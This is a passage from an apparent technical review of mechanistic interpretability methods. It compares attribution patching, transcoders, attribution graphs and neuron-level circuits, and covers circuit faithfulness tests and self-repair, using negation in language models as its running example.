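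| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The correction works very well for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. For factual recall, the errors remain large in every model Zhang and Wang tested, even with five steps. Integrating the gradient along each head's own path did about as well as the five-step method, but they estimate that this would take about 25 days per task on one GPU for Llama-3.1-8B.

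They also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. The score is 2 in the saturation example, well above their suggested warning level of 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this level flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that wrong. Calculating the score takes the same extra pass as the single correction, so it saves work mainly by showing where to use the multi-step version or activation patching.

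### An early head that attribution patching missed

Such an error can exclude an important head from a circuit. Activation patching ranked head 4.11 in GPT-2 small seventh of 144 heads by effect on the indirect-object task. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, which would exclude it from a circuit of 26 heads. The single correction raised it to 12th.

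Zhang and Wang describe head 4.11 as a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues used path patching to identify it as a previous-token head. Its place in the circuit may explain the error in the gradient-based estimate of its effect. The head changes where the induction heads attend, and their output then passes through the S-inhibition heads and changes where the name movers attend. Its effect therefore passes through two shifts of attention before reaching the output, and gradients approximate such shifts poorly.

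A head that copies information from "not" to "good" in an early layer could be far from the output. Gradient methods may therefore underestimate the heads that start integrating context and favour those that pass the result to the output. Researchers should test early heads with activation patching before excluding them.

The methods differ most in how many runs they need for each pair of prompts.

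| Method | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Path patching | separate runs for every path |
| ACDC | one forward pass for every edge tested |
| EAP | two forward passes and one backward pass |
| EAP-IG with m steps | the saved runs, plus about m forward and m backward passes |
| Relevance patching | two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Second-order correction | one more backward pass than attribution patching |

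Zhang and Wang scored all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds with EAP and 4.9 seconds with EAP-IG. Both methods are fast enough that there is little reason to save time by using EAP, which is less accurate.

### Rankings on a shared benchmark

Since 2025, researchers have compared discovery methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which covers four models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used MIB, explains the scoring. Each method supplies circuits of several sizes, and the benchmark measures how much of the model's behaviour each circuit preserves (its faithfulness). A score of 1 means the circuit performs like the full model.

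MIB summarises the resulting curve with two measures. CPR is the area under the curve, so higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers. This improves its CPR but worsens its CMD, so the two measures can conflict.

Attribution-based methods and methods that learn which edges to keep did best when the benchmark appeared. Later results depend on the measure. Zhang and Wang report these scores for the indirect-object task.

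| Method | GPT-2 small, CPR | GPT-2 small, CMD | Gemma-2-2B, CPR | Gemma-2-2B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.19 | 0.035 | 1.28 | 0.045 |
| EAP-IG | 1.83 | 0.032 | 3.29 | 0.054 |
| One correction | 2.11 | 0.025 | 1.35 | 0.051 |
| Five corrected steps | 2.24 | 0.025 | 2.15 | 0.054 |

In Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG has by far the best CPR, but plain EAP has the best CMD. The five-step method beat both EAP and EAP-IG on both measures in the other five combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang tested. They were comparing their own method with older ones, though, and they left out relevance patching and the competition's entries.

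Some of the improvement comes from choosing edges better rather than scoring them better. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), a competition entry, replaced the greedy search with integer programming, which looks for the connected set of edges that is best as a whole. For CPR, it also resampled the data and preferred edges whose scores stayed positive.

The newest comparison, *Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), scores circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks. The MAttr method had the highest CPR for faithfulness but did worst on CMD, so no method is best overall. Most of MAttr's lead in CPR came from scores above 1. Even a faithful circuit may be the wrong one. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), the worse of two candidates scored higher on faithfulness in 13 to 24 per cent of comparisons on one set of tasks.

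CMD is more useful than CPR for mapping negation. The late attention in Llama that promotes "frog" after "not an amphibian" works against the right answer, so a method that maximises CPR would tend to leave it out. The resulting circuit might be more accurate than Llama but wouldn't explain Llama's mistakes.

### Keeping token positions apart

The indirect-object circuit makes sense only if we know the token position where each head acts. The previous-token heads act at "went", the duplicate-token heads at the second "John", and the name movers at the last token. Most automated searches discard this information. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that they either keep or remove each edge for the whole text.

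Suppose an edge from a head to an MLP block scores +0.5 at "good", where the block combines the word with "not", and −0.5 at the last token, where it pushes the model toward the wrong answer. The scores add up to zero, so the search drops the edge. If both scores were +0.5, the search would keep the edge, but the graph would show one connection for two separate steps. The first changes how the model represents a word, and the second uses the result to choose an answer.

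Taking absolute values before adding the scores would prevent the cancellation but not the merging. Scoring every edge separately at each position prevents both. For the 14-token "Mary" and "John" prompt, this means about 455,000 scores for GPT-2 small. Gradient methods can calculate them in the same passes as before, because each pass already produces a gradient at every position. ACDC would need a separate test for each score.

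Prompts of different lengths pose another problem, because the fifth token may be "not" in one sentence and "good" in the next. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) extended EAP to separate positions and handled varying lengths with a "schema", which divides each text into spans, such as the subject or the verb, and matches spans with similar meanings across examples. The resulting circuits balanced size and faithfulness better than earlier ones.

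The choice of spans limits what a search can find. A schema that treats "not good" as one span would hide the step in which information moves from "not" to "good". A researcher studying contextual integration would need separate spans for the negation and the negated word, and probably for the punctuation too, since commas can store sentiment.

Path patching can then test one route through particular positions. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) did this for rhyming couplets in Gemma-3-27B, where information about the last word of the first line (the rhyme word) has to reach the line break before the model writes the second line. Replacing the outputs of five heads at the line break had about three-quarters of the effect of replacing the whole residual vector there. Because those heads could also have taken information from other words, the paper used a two-stage version of path patching to isolate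 the route from the rhyme word through the heads to the line break and on to the output.

The equivalent route for negation would run from "not" through a chosen head to "good", and from there to the answer. A researcher would first change only the vector at "not" and record the head's new output at "good", then insert that output into an otherwise unchanged run. A shift in the answer would show that the head carries information from "not" to "good" and that the model uses it there.

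## Looking inside heads and MLP blocks

A route from "not" through one head to "good" shows what that head does in one kind of sentence, but the same head may do unrelated work elsewhere. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Earlier work had found that the head helps the model keep track of line width. On a wider range of text, the head has three behaviours:

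- At a line break, it attends to the previous line break, which is the behaviour already known.
- At the end of a split word, it attends to the start, as from "ability" to "interpret". This is a step in detokenization.
- At the end of a year, it attends to the first digit, as from "776" to "1" in "1776".

The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for these behaviours, so the behaviours are probably distinct. Even a behaviour that looks simple can have odd limits. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

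A narrow task can also make a head look more specialised than it is. Another head in Haiku was known for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it seems to copy whatever content the model has marked as relevant, though Luger and colleagues aren't certain that this is all it does. Similarly, a head that moves "not" to "good" might move any modifier to the next word, in which case calling it a negation head would be a mistake.

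One function can also involve many heads. Kadem and Zheng recount that in 2019 Michel and colleagues removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time and found that most contributed little. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of Haiku's heads to stop it from completing a repeated name. They needed fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of all the other heads, so much of the apparent spread came from later heads compensating for the intervention.

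### Superposition

Neurons have a similar problem, and the usual explanation is superposition. A model in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that aren't at right angles to one another. In an invented example, a vector of two numbers represents three features:

"not" = (1, 0)

"good" = (−0.5, 0.87)

"film" = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, a later component multiplies each number in the vector by the matching number in the feature's direction and adds the results. If the total is below zero, it treats the feature as absent. When only "good" is active, the totals for "not", "good" and "film" are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so only "good" counts as present, which is correct. But the first number in the vector is −0.5 for both "good" and "film", so that number alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

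If "not" and "good" are both active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The component still detects the right pair, but at half strength. If all three features are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works only when few features are active at once. Contextual integration needs information about a word and its context at the same position, so this interference can affect it. However, a model with 768 dimensions has far more room to keep the two apart.

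A neuron always writes in one direction. If it responds to two unrelated things, later components can distinguish them only by using other neurons. A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 independent directions, so it can keep several functions distinct without relying on other heads. Luger and colleagues therefore distinguish a head having several functions from superposition. They suspect that some functions exist only across groups of heads, but know of no confirmed case in a real language model.

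### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It takes an activation vector x and calculates a much longer list of feature activations f, nearly all of them zero, from which it rebuilds x:

f = g(W_enc · (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x ≈ W_dec · f + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, the b terms are learned constants, and g is a non-linear function that sets weak activations to zero. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct its input accurately with few active features, then label each feature by reading the texts where it is most active. In the invented example, a good autoencoder would recover the three features from the two numbers.

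An autoencoder describes what a vector contains, but not how an MLP block computed it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that a typical feature combines many neurons, each with its own non-linear function, so tracing it back through the block produces an unmanageable circuit. They use a transcoder instead, which predicts the block's output from its input through a wider layer of sparsely active features.

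*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. When it replaced all the MLP blocks, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.

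### A graph from "Dallas" to "Austin"

Matching half of the predictions isn't enough to explain a particular output, so Ameisen and colleagues make two corrections for each prompt they study. They add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, as "error nodes", and they hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output, and the input to each feature is a simple sum:

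input to feature t = Σ (activation of source s) · (weight from s to t)

The sources are earlier features, token embeddings and error nodes. Each term in the sum is an edge, and the edges form an attribution graph from the input tokens to the output. Pruning typically removes 90 per cent of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent, but hundreds of nodes often remain. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

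Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using a transcoder with 30 million features. One graph shows how the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

1. Features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas.
2. Features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals.
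3. The Texas features and the capital-naming features together activate features that promote "Austin".

A shortcut that skips the reasoning about Texas operates alongside this route.

The researchers tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the capital-naming ones, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features did the reverse. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku represents the state as an intermediate step.

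The graph starts with features for particular words and ends with a meaning that depends on several of them, but the last step may need only addition. "Austin" can win because it gets support both as something Texan and as a capital. Negation is harder, and a rule that Ameisen and colleagues derived for arithmetic shows why. If each word adds a fixed amount to a feature's input, then

input("not good") + input("very bad") = input("not bad") + input("very good")

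because each side contains every word once. Suppose a feature for criticism is active on both phrases on the left. Then at least one phrase on the right must also activate it, even though both are praise. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, such as a feature for "not good" whose output a later feature for criticism can read. The same limit applies to GPT-2's neurons, each of which also responds to a single sum. It doesn't strictly apply to the neurons in Llama, which multiply two sums together.

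### What reconstruction leaves out

The intermediate feature for "not good" could easily be missing from a graph. If the transcoder hasn't learned it, its effect goes into an error node, which has no label and no incoming edges. The graph can then show that something at "good" mattered, but not that it came from "not". *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that error nodes can carry a substantial share of the influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes.

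More accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a transcoder shows the steps the model actually takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on a toy model whose true circuit was known. The transcoders could replace a circuit of several steps with a sum of single steps that matched its behaviour. The penalty on active features encouraged this, because skipping a step means activating fewer features. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary, but a cross-layer transcoder could in principle skip the step in which a model combines "not" with "good".

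### Why a head attends where it does

The frozen attention patterns leave a larger gap. An attribution graph includes the information that heads move between positions, but it doesn't explain why they attend to those positions. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem when Haiku completed the French for "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", but the features for "opposite" seemed to act mainly by changing where heads attended, so the graph couldn't show their role in the switch from "small" to "large". Newer work often accepts the same limit. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) treats attention as constant when it traces how information that a probe can read arises inside a model.

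For contextual integration, the missing part may be the most important one. A graph for "The film was not good" could show information from "not" arriving at "good" without explaining why the head chose "not" over "film". Kamath and colleagues address this by splitting the attention score itself. If the vectors at the attending and attended positions are both sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

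score = Σ a_m · a_n · (d_m · W_QK · d_n) + terms for constants and errors

Here a_m and d_m are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending position, and a_n and d_n are those of a feature at the attended position. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already split scores this way in a model that plays the board game Othello. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) described how to trace what a head moved and then why it attended there.

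Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of a graph. This is difficult when two features are many layers apart, because the number of chains of heads between them grows exponentially. They avoid the problem by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But this makes edges through MLP blocks nonlinear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt studied.

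In the French example, a small set of heads carried the edges from "small" to "large", and features for "opposite" at the attending position raised those heads' attention scores. When the researchers suppressed those features, Haiku began to predict synonyms of "small", such as "faible". Suppressing features for adjectives at the attended position had a similar but weaker effect.

### Heads that check whether two words fit

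Another of their examples is closer to negation, because the answer depends on the relation between two words. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Information from "banana" reaches the position of the colour word in both cases, but through different heads.

Kamath and colleagues call them concordance and discordance heads. The pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the scores of the concordance heads and lowers those of the discordance heads, and the pair "red" and "banana" does the opposite. The concordance heads write features for a plausible property, while the discordance heads write features for a statement that doesn't fit. They found no clear sign that Haiku first works out that bananas are yellow and then compares the colours.

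To test this, they weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, changing only the input that determines where these heads attend. The discordance heads began to attend to "banana", the concordance heads attended to it less, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads seem to check sums such as "18+5=23". An attribution graph with fixed attention would contain the edges from "banana" but omit the comparison that determines which heads carry them.

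This also means that attention heads, as well as MLP blocks, can do some of the combining. In negation, one head could handle "not" before positive words and another "not" before negative words. Splitting their attention scores into feature pairs would reveal this arrangement.

A head divides its attention among positions, so a high score doesn't always mean strong attention. If the only other token scores as high as "not", each gets half the attention. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the pairs that kept a head from attending elsewhere. Errors in the autoencoders also limit the method. In a multiple-choice example, error nodes hid how Haiku had recognised the correct answer.

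### Newer work on attention scores

*HeadVis* extends the same analysis to any pair of tokens and shows why looking only at the tokens can be misleading. One head in Haiku tends to attend between things that don't belong together. In 98 per cent of 185 sentences that each listed five cities, one of them from the wrong country, the head attended from the country's name most strongly to the foreign city.

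In a passage about a trip to Zambia, however, the same head at "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") gave 0.87 of its attention to the word "a" in a phrase about having a laugh. Luger and colleagues found that an earlier head had copied features for Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to "a". When they changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell to 0.08. An attention map would have shown "a" as the source of the context. Similarly, a head that appears to ignore "not" might be reading information about it from a comma.

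Some researchers look for the relevant directions without training an autoencoder. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional signals from earlier components that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space in which a head compares positions into a few interpretable parts. It also reports how much of the attention score those parts leave unexplained, which a list of the strongest feature pairs wouldn't show.

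### Plain neurons as the unit

Learned features take a lot of computation to train and always leave some error. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked whether a model's own MLP neurons would work as well. They used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of sentence that test subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". For each kind, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the result on 40 other pairs.

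They kept the highest-ranked neurons, set all the others to their average activation, and measured the logit difference between the two verbs:

faithfulness = (LD circuit − LD none) / (LD full − LD none)

Here "none" means that every neuron is set to its average. They also did the reverse, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages. The same formula then gives a completeness score, which should be close to 0 if the circuit contains everything that matters.

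About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, and the paper's abstract gives around 100 as the number needed to control the behaviour. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two. Circuits of sparse autoencoder features needed about as many units. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons also came close to autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons favoured learned features over neurons partly because they usually broke up the block's summed output instead of its neuron activations. Circuits built from that output had to be about 100 times larger. Single neurons are meaningful units because the non-linear function acts on each one separately, which it does not do for the individual numbers in the summed output. The earlier comparisons also used integrated gradients, and replacing that method with relevance patching removed most of the remaining difference between neurons and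 learned features.

Arora and colleagues then traced the Dallas question in the chat version of the same Llama model. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups much like those in Haiku. The Texas group has only two neurons, and suppressing both made Llama name the capital of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

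These groups are less clear evidence of word detection. The "Dallas" group also has two neurons, but according to their descriptions, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Neither neuron alone identifies the word "Dallas". The model may identify it from a pattern across many neurons, or from the embedding, and use these two only to narrow the region.

### Neurons or learned features

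The best argument for analyzing neurons is that they are part of the model. Researchers don't have to train a substitute such as a transcoder, so a claim about a neuron can still be wrong, but not because the substitute approximated the MLP block badly. Circuits made of neurons also have no error nodes, and the same neurons are available at every stage of training.

Learned features may be easier to understand than neurons. A circuit with few neurons isn't necessarily readable. Arora and colleagues had to select fewer than a tenth of the Dallas neurons by hand, and they list the number of neurons as a limitation. The connections are even harder to understand, because their best method needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80 per cent faithfulness on subject–verb agreement.

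Neither side has run the most useful comparison, which is to apply the same tracing method to neurons and transcoders in the same model. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoders instead. Ameisen and colleagues compared their transcoder with neurons, but only by switching off neurons below a threshold, and Arora and colleagues object that Ameisen's group never applied its tracing method to neurons. Agreement is also a simple task with two possible answers, whereas negation has to work for thousands of words. A small circuit for "not good" might therefore share few neurons with one for "not open".

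A circuit made of neurons doesn't explain attention either. In the "secretaries" sentences, the important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" are mostly in the middle layers and track whether the noun is plural. Those at "cars" are in very late layers and track the form of the verb. Heads must carry the information from the earlier positions to "cars", but the circuit contains only neurons, and every head runs normally. Relevance patching also holds the attention patterns fixed. The 200 neurons are therefore enough only in combination with heads that aren't in the circuit.

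### What each unit can establish

| Unit | Word detection | Contextual integration |
|---|---|---|
| MLP block | can show that the output at "good" depends on the word, but not which part of the block responds | can show that the model needs the block once "not" has arrived, but not whether the block combines the words or passes on a finished result |
| Attention head | can show that a word's identity reaches another position, but not where the model first recognised the word | can show which positions exchange information, but not which of the head's functions is at work |
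| Neuron | can show a response to one word in every context, but other neurons may also carry the word | can show a response to "not good" that neither word produces alone, but not how "not" got there |
| Learned feature | can suggest a readable label for a word, but the label may be too broad or too narrow | can show which features produce a combined meaning, but not why a head attended, unless the researcher also splits the attention score |

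A map of contextual integration has to include heads, but a head's number alone isn't specific enough if the head also joins split words and tracks line breaks. To describe negation more precisely, researchers would name the head, the pair of features that makes it attend from "good" to "not", the feature it writes at "good", and the neurons or transcoder features that respond to the result. They could then test this description by changing only that pair of features and leaving the head's other functions alone.

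## Testing whether a circuit is the right one

A proposed circuit is a hypothesis about which parts of a model produce a behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit against three criteria. All three use F, the average logit difference that remains after ablating every component outside a chosen set. Below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and C \ K is the circuit without the components in a set K.

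- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| should be small, so the circuit performs about as well as the full model.
- Completeness: |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every subset K of the circuit, so the same damage affects the circuit and the model alike.
- Minimality: for every component v in the circuit, there should be some K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large, so v matters at least when certain other components are missing.

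In an invented example, heads A and B can each carry "not" to "good", MLP block D combines the two words, and head E contributes nothing. The logit difference is 4 if D and at least one of A and B work, and 0 otherwise.

| Circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, D | yes | no: without A, the circuit scores 0 but the model still scores 4 | yes |
| A, B, D | yes | yes | yes |
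| A, B, D, E | yes | yes | no: removing E never changes the score |

The minimality test removes a set K of other components before testing each one, because components can be redundant. In the second circuit, removing A doesn't change the score while B is present, but lowers it from 4 to 0 once B is gone.

The 26-head circuit for "Mary" and "John" reached 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's logit difference, falling 0.46 short of the model's 3.56. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed only about 1 per cent. Completeness was harder to establish. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads affected the circuit and the model similarly, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two up to 3.09 apart, most of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

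They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the negative name movers. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, smaller than the 26-head circuit's, probably because omitting the heads that lower the score of "Mary" made up for other omissions. Faithfulness alone would therefore have favored the simpler circuit, even though removing heads at random easily showed that it was less complete.

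### How the test affects the score

The 87 per cent figure also depends on how the researchers ablated the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. They then retested the "Mary" and "John" circuit using different procedures.

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
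|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | lower |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over more reference prompts | higher |
| Begin prompts with "John and Mary" instead of "Mary and John" | higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

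When researchers ablate whole heads, the remaining heads can still exchange information through connections that the circuit doesn't include. Ablating connections prevents this. The proposed circuit specifies both connections and token positions, so ablating by connection and position matches it best. The median score in that test was well over 100 per cent, so the circuit favoured "Mary" more strongly than GPT-2 does.

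The order of averaging matters because some prompts have a logit difference near zero. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 0.5. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85 per cent, but averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75 and 500, gives 288 per cent.

Averages also hide large differences between prompts. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences.

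Some of these choices change what the circuit has to do. Zero ablation removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the components that supply it. Mean ablation over similar prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only needs the components that determine which name comes next. Neither circuit is wrong, but a researcher who claims to have found the circuit for a behaviour has to specify the ablation.

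### Backup heads and self-repair

Completeness is hard to achieve mainly because of redundancy. The backup heads in the "Mary" and "John" circuit compensate so well that when Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Before the ablation, four of the eight backups already behaved much like name movers, while the others behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

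Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found the same compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. The 70 per cent recovery that Heimersheim and Nanda cite comes from the middle layers of this model.

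Part of the recovery came from later attention layers contributing more. The rest came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading candidate. Once the attention layer was removed, that candidate had less support and the blocks lowered its score less. McGrath and colleagues warn that the neurons in such blocks may have no clear meaning in terms of the input text, because they respond to the model's intermediate results.

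Negative heads can compensate in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small account for 39 per cent of the recovery after the name movers are ablated. These heads suppress a name that earlier heads have promoted, so they suppress it less when those heads stop promoting it. Other backup heads use a different mechanism.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the right token. They define

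self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3. Self-repair has been found in many later heads across several families of models.

Possibly 30 per cent of the compensation comes from the rescaling step before the unembedding, which divides the final vector by a measure of its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, including 0.5 from the head, and removing the head increases the remaining 9.5 by 2 per cent. The new logit is 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component's output has changed.

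The kind of ablation also affects this. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M helped most, the rescaling amplified the remaining logits in 91 per cent of cases under resample ablation and in every case under zero ablation. Zeroing a different head in that model could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed factor. A large direct effect with a small ablation effect is a useful warning of self-repair, but only for heads that write to the output. In the Chinchilla model, early layers had large ablation effects and almost no direct effect, and an early head that moves information about "not" to "good" would probably be similar. For such a head, researchers can hold the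 later components at their original values or ablate the suspected backups along with the head.

### Consistency across examples and specificity to a task

Even a complete circuit might consist of components that the model needs for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits are consistent across examples of a task and specific to that task. They tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks, including addition, science questions and the "Mary" and "John" task. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10 per cent of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of its examples.

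Specificity was measured by comparing the accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit was zeroed with the average loss from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Measure | Scoring method | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit (%) | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 3.9 |
| | relevance patching | 78.4 | 4.5 |
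| Extra accuracy lost when ablating the task's own circuit (percentage points) | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 29.4 |
| | relevance patching | 5.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were therefore consistent but hardly specific, while the reverse was true of neuron circuits. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions. In Gemma-2-2B, features from sparse autoencoders behaved much like neurons, so switching to them didn't solve the problem.

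In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks, half of the model's 28, and three were attention heads. One of these heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task.

Li and Subramani's comparisons of pairs of circuits count against the idea that attention heads do the task-specific work. Removing the components that belonged to only one circuit in a pair generally harmed other tasks about as much as that circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, as removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on other tasks.

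The circuits' size and make-up partly explain this. Gemma-2-2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, so the top 10 per cent is about 23 components. In the two Gemma models, 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLP blocks. A circuit of 23 components would therefore contain about 22 of the 26 blocks, and removing that many would ruin performance on almost any task. The experiment shows that EAP-IG selects nearly the same blocks for every task, but not that each block has the same function in each task.

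The two scoring methods also produced different circuits for the same task, with an average overlap of only 0.23 (the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either). EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. At this level, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did.

### Whether an MLP block "detects words"

These results weaken any claim that an MLP block detects words if the claim is based on the model needing that block to process them. GPT-2 small needs its first MLP block for the "Mary" and "John" task, but removing the block would probably also damage performance on sentiment, addition and most other tasks, so the damage doesn't identify the block's function.

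A change in a block's output after a word swap doesn't show that the block detects polarity either. The first block's input at "good" contains that word's embedding, so its output will almost certainly change when "bad" replaces "good", as will the output of any early block that reads this position. To claim that a block detects polarity, researchers would have to show that exchanging its output between "good" and "bad" changes the predicted sentiment, while exchanging it between equally different words of the same polarity doesn't.

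Even a successful test might support only a claim about some of the block's neurons. If 40 of its 3,072 neurons carry the polarity and the others do unrelated work, "this block contains neurons that detect polarity" is more accurate than "this block detects polarity". A further difficulty, suggested by Li and Subramani's neuron results, is that the relevant neurons may differ from one sentence to the next.

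### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers usually can't check whether another circuit would have passed the same tests, because even GPT-2 small has too many possible circuits to list. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, made this check possible by training a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR. XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

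Simple negation has the same logical form as XOR. A phrase such as "good" or "not bad" is praise when either the adjective is positive or a negation precedes it, but not both. A model could compute this in at least two ways.

- Praise = ("good" without "not") or ("bad" with "not")
- Praise = ("good" or "not" is present), except when both are present

The first needs an intermediate signal for "not bad", and the second needs one for "not good". They give the same answers, but they imply different things about what the model represents.

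Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in the network that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activations responded to interventions as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

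As each hidden layer grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that began with a circuit rose from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less of the network unused. Language models perform many tasks, so the results from these toy networks may overstate the ambiguity in language models. However, Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to demonstrate it.

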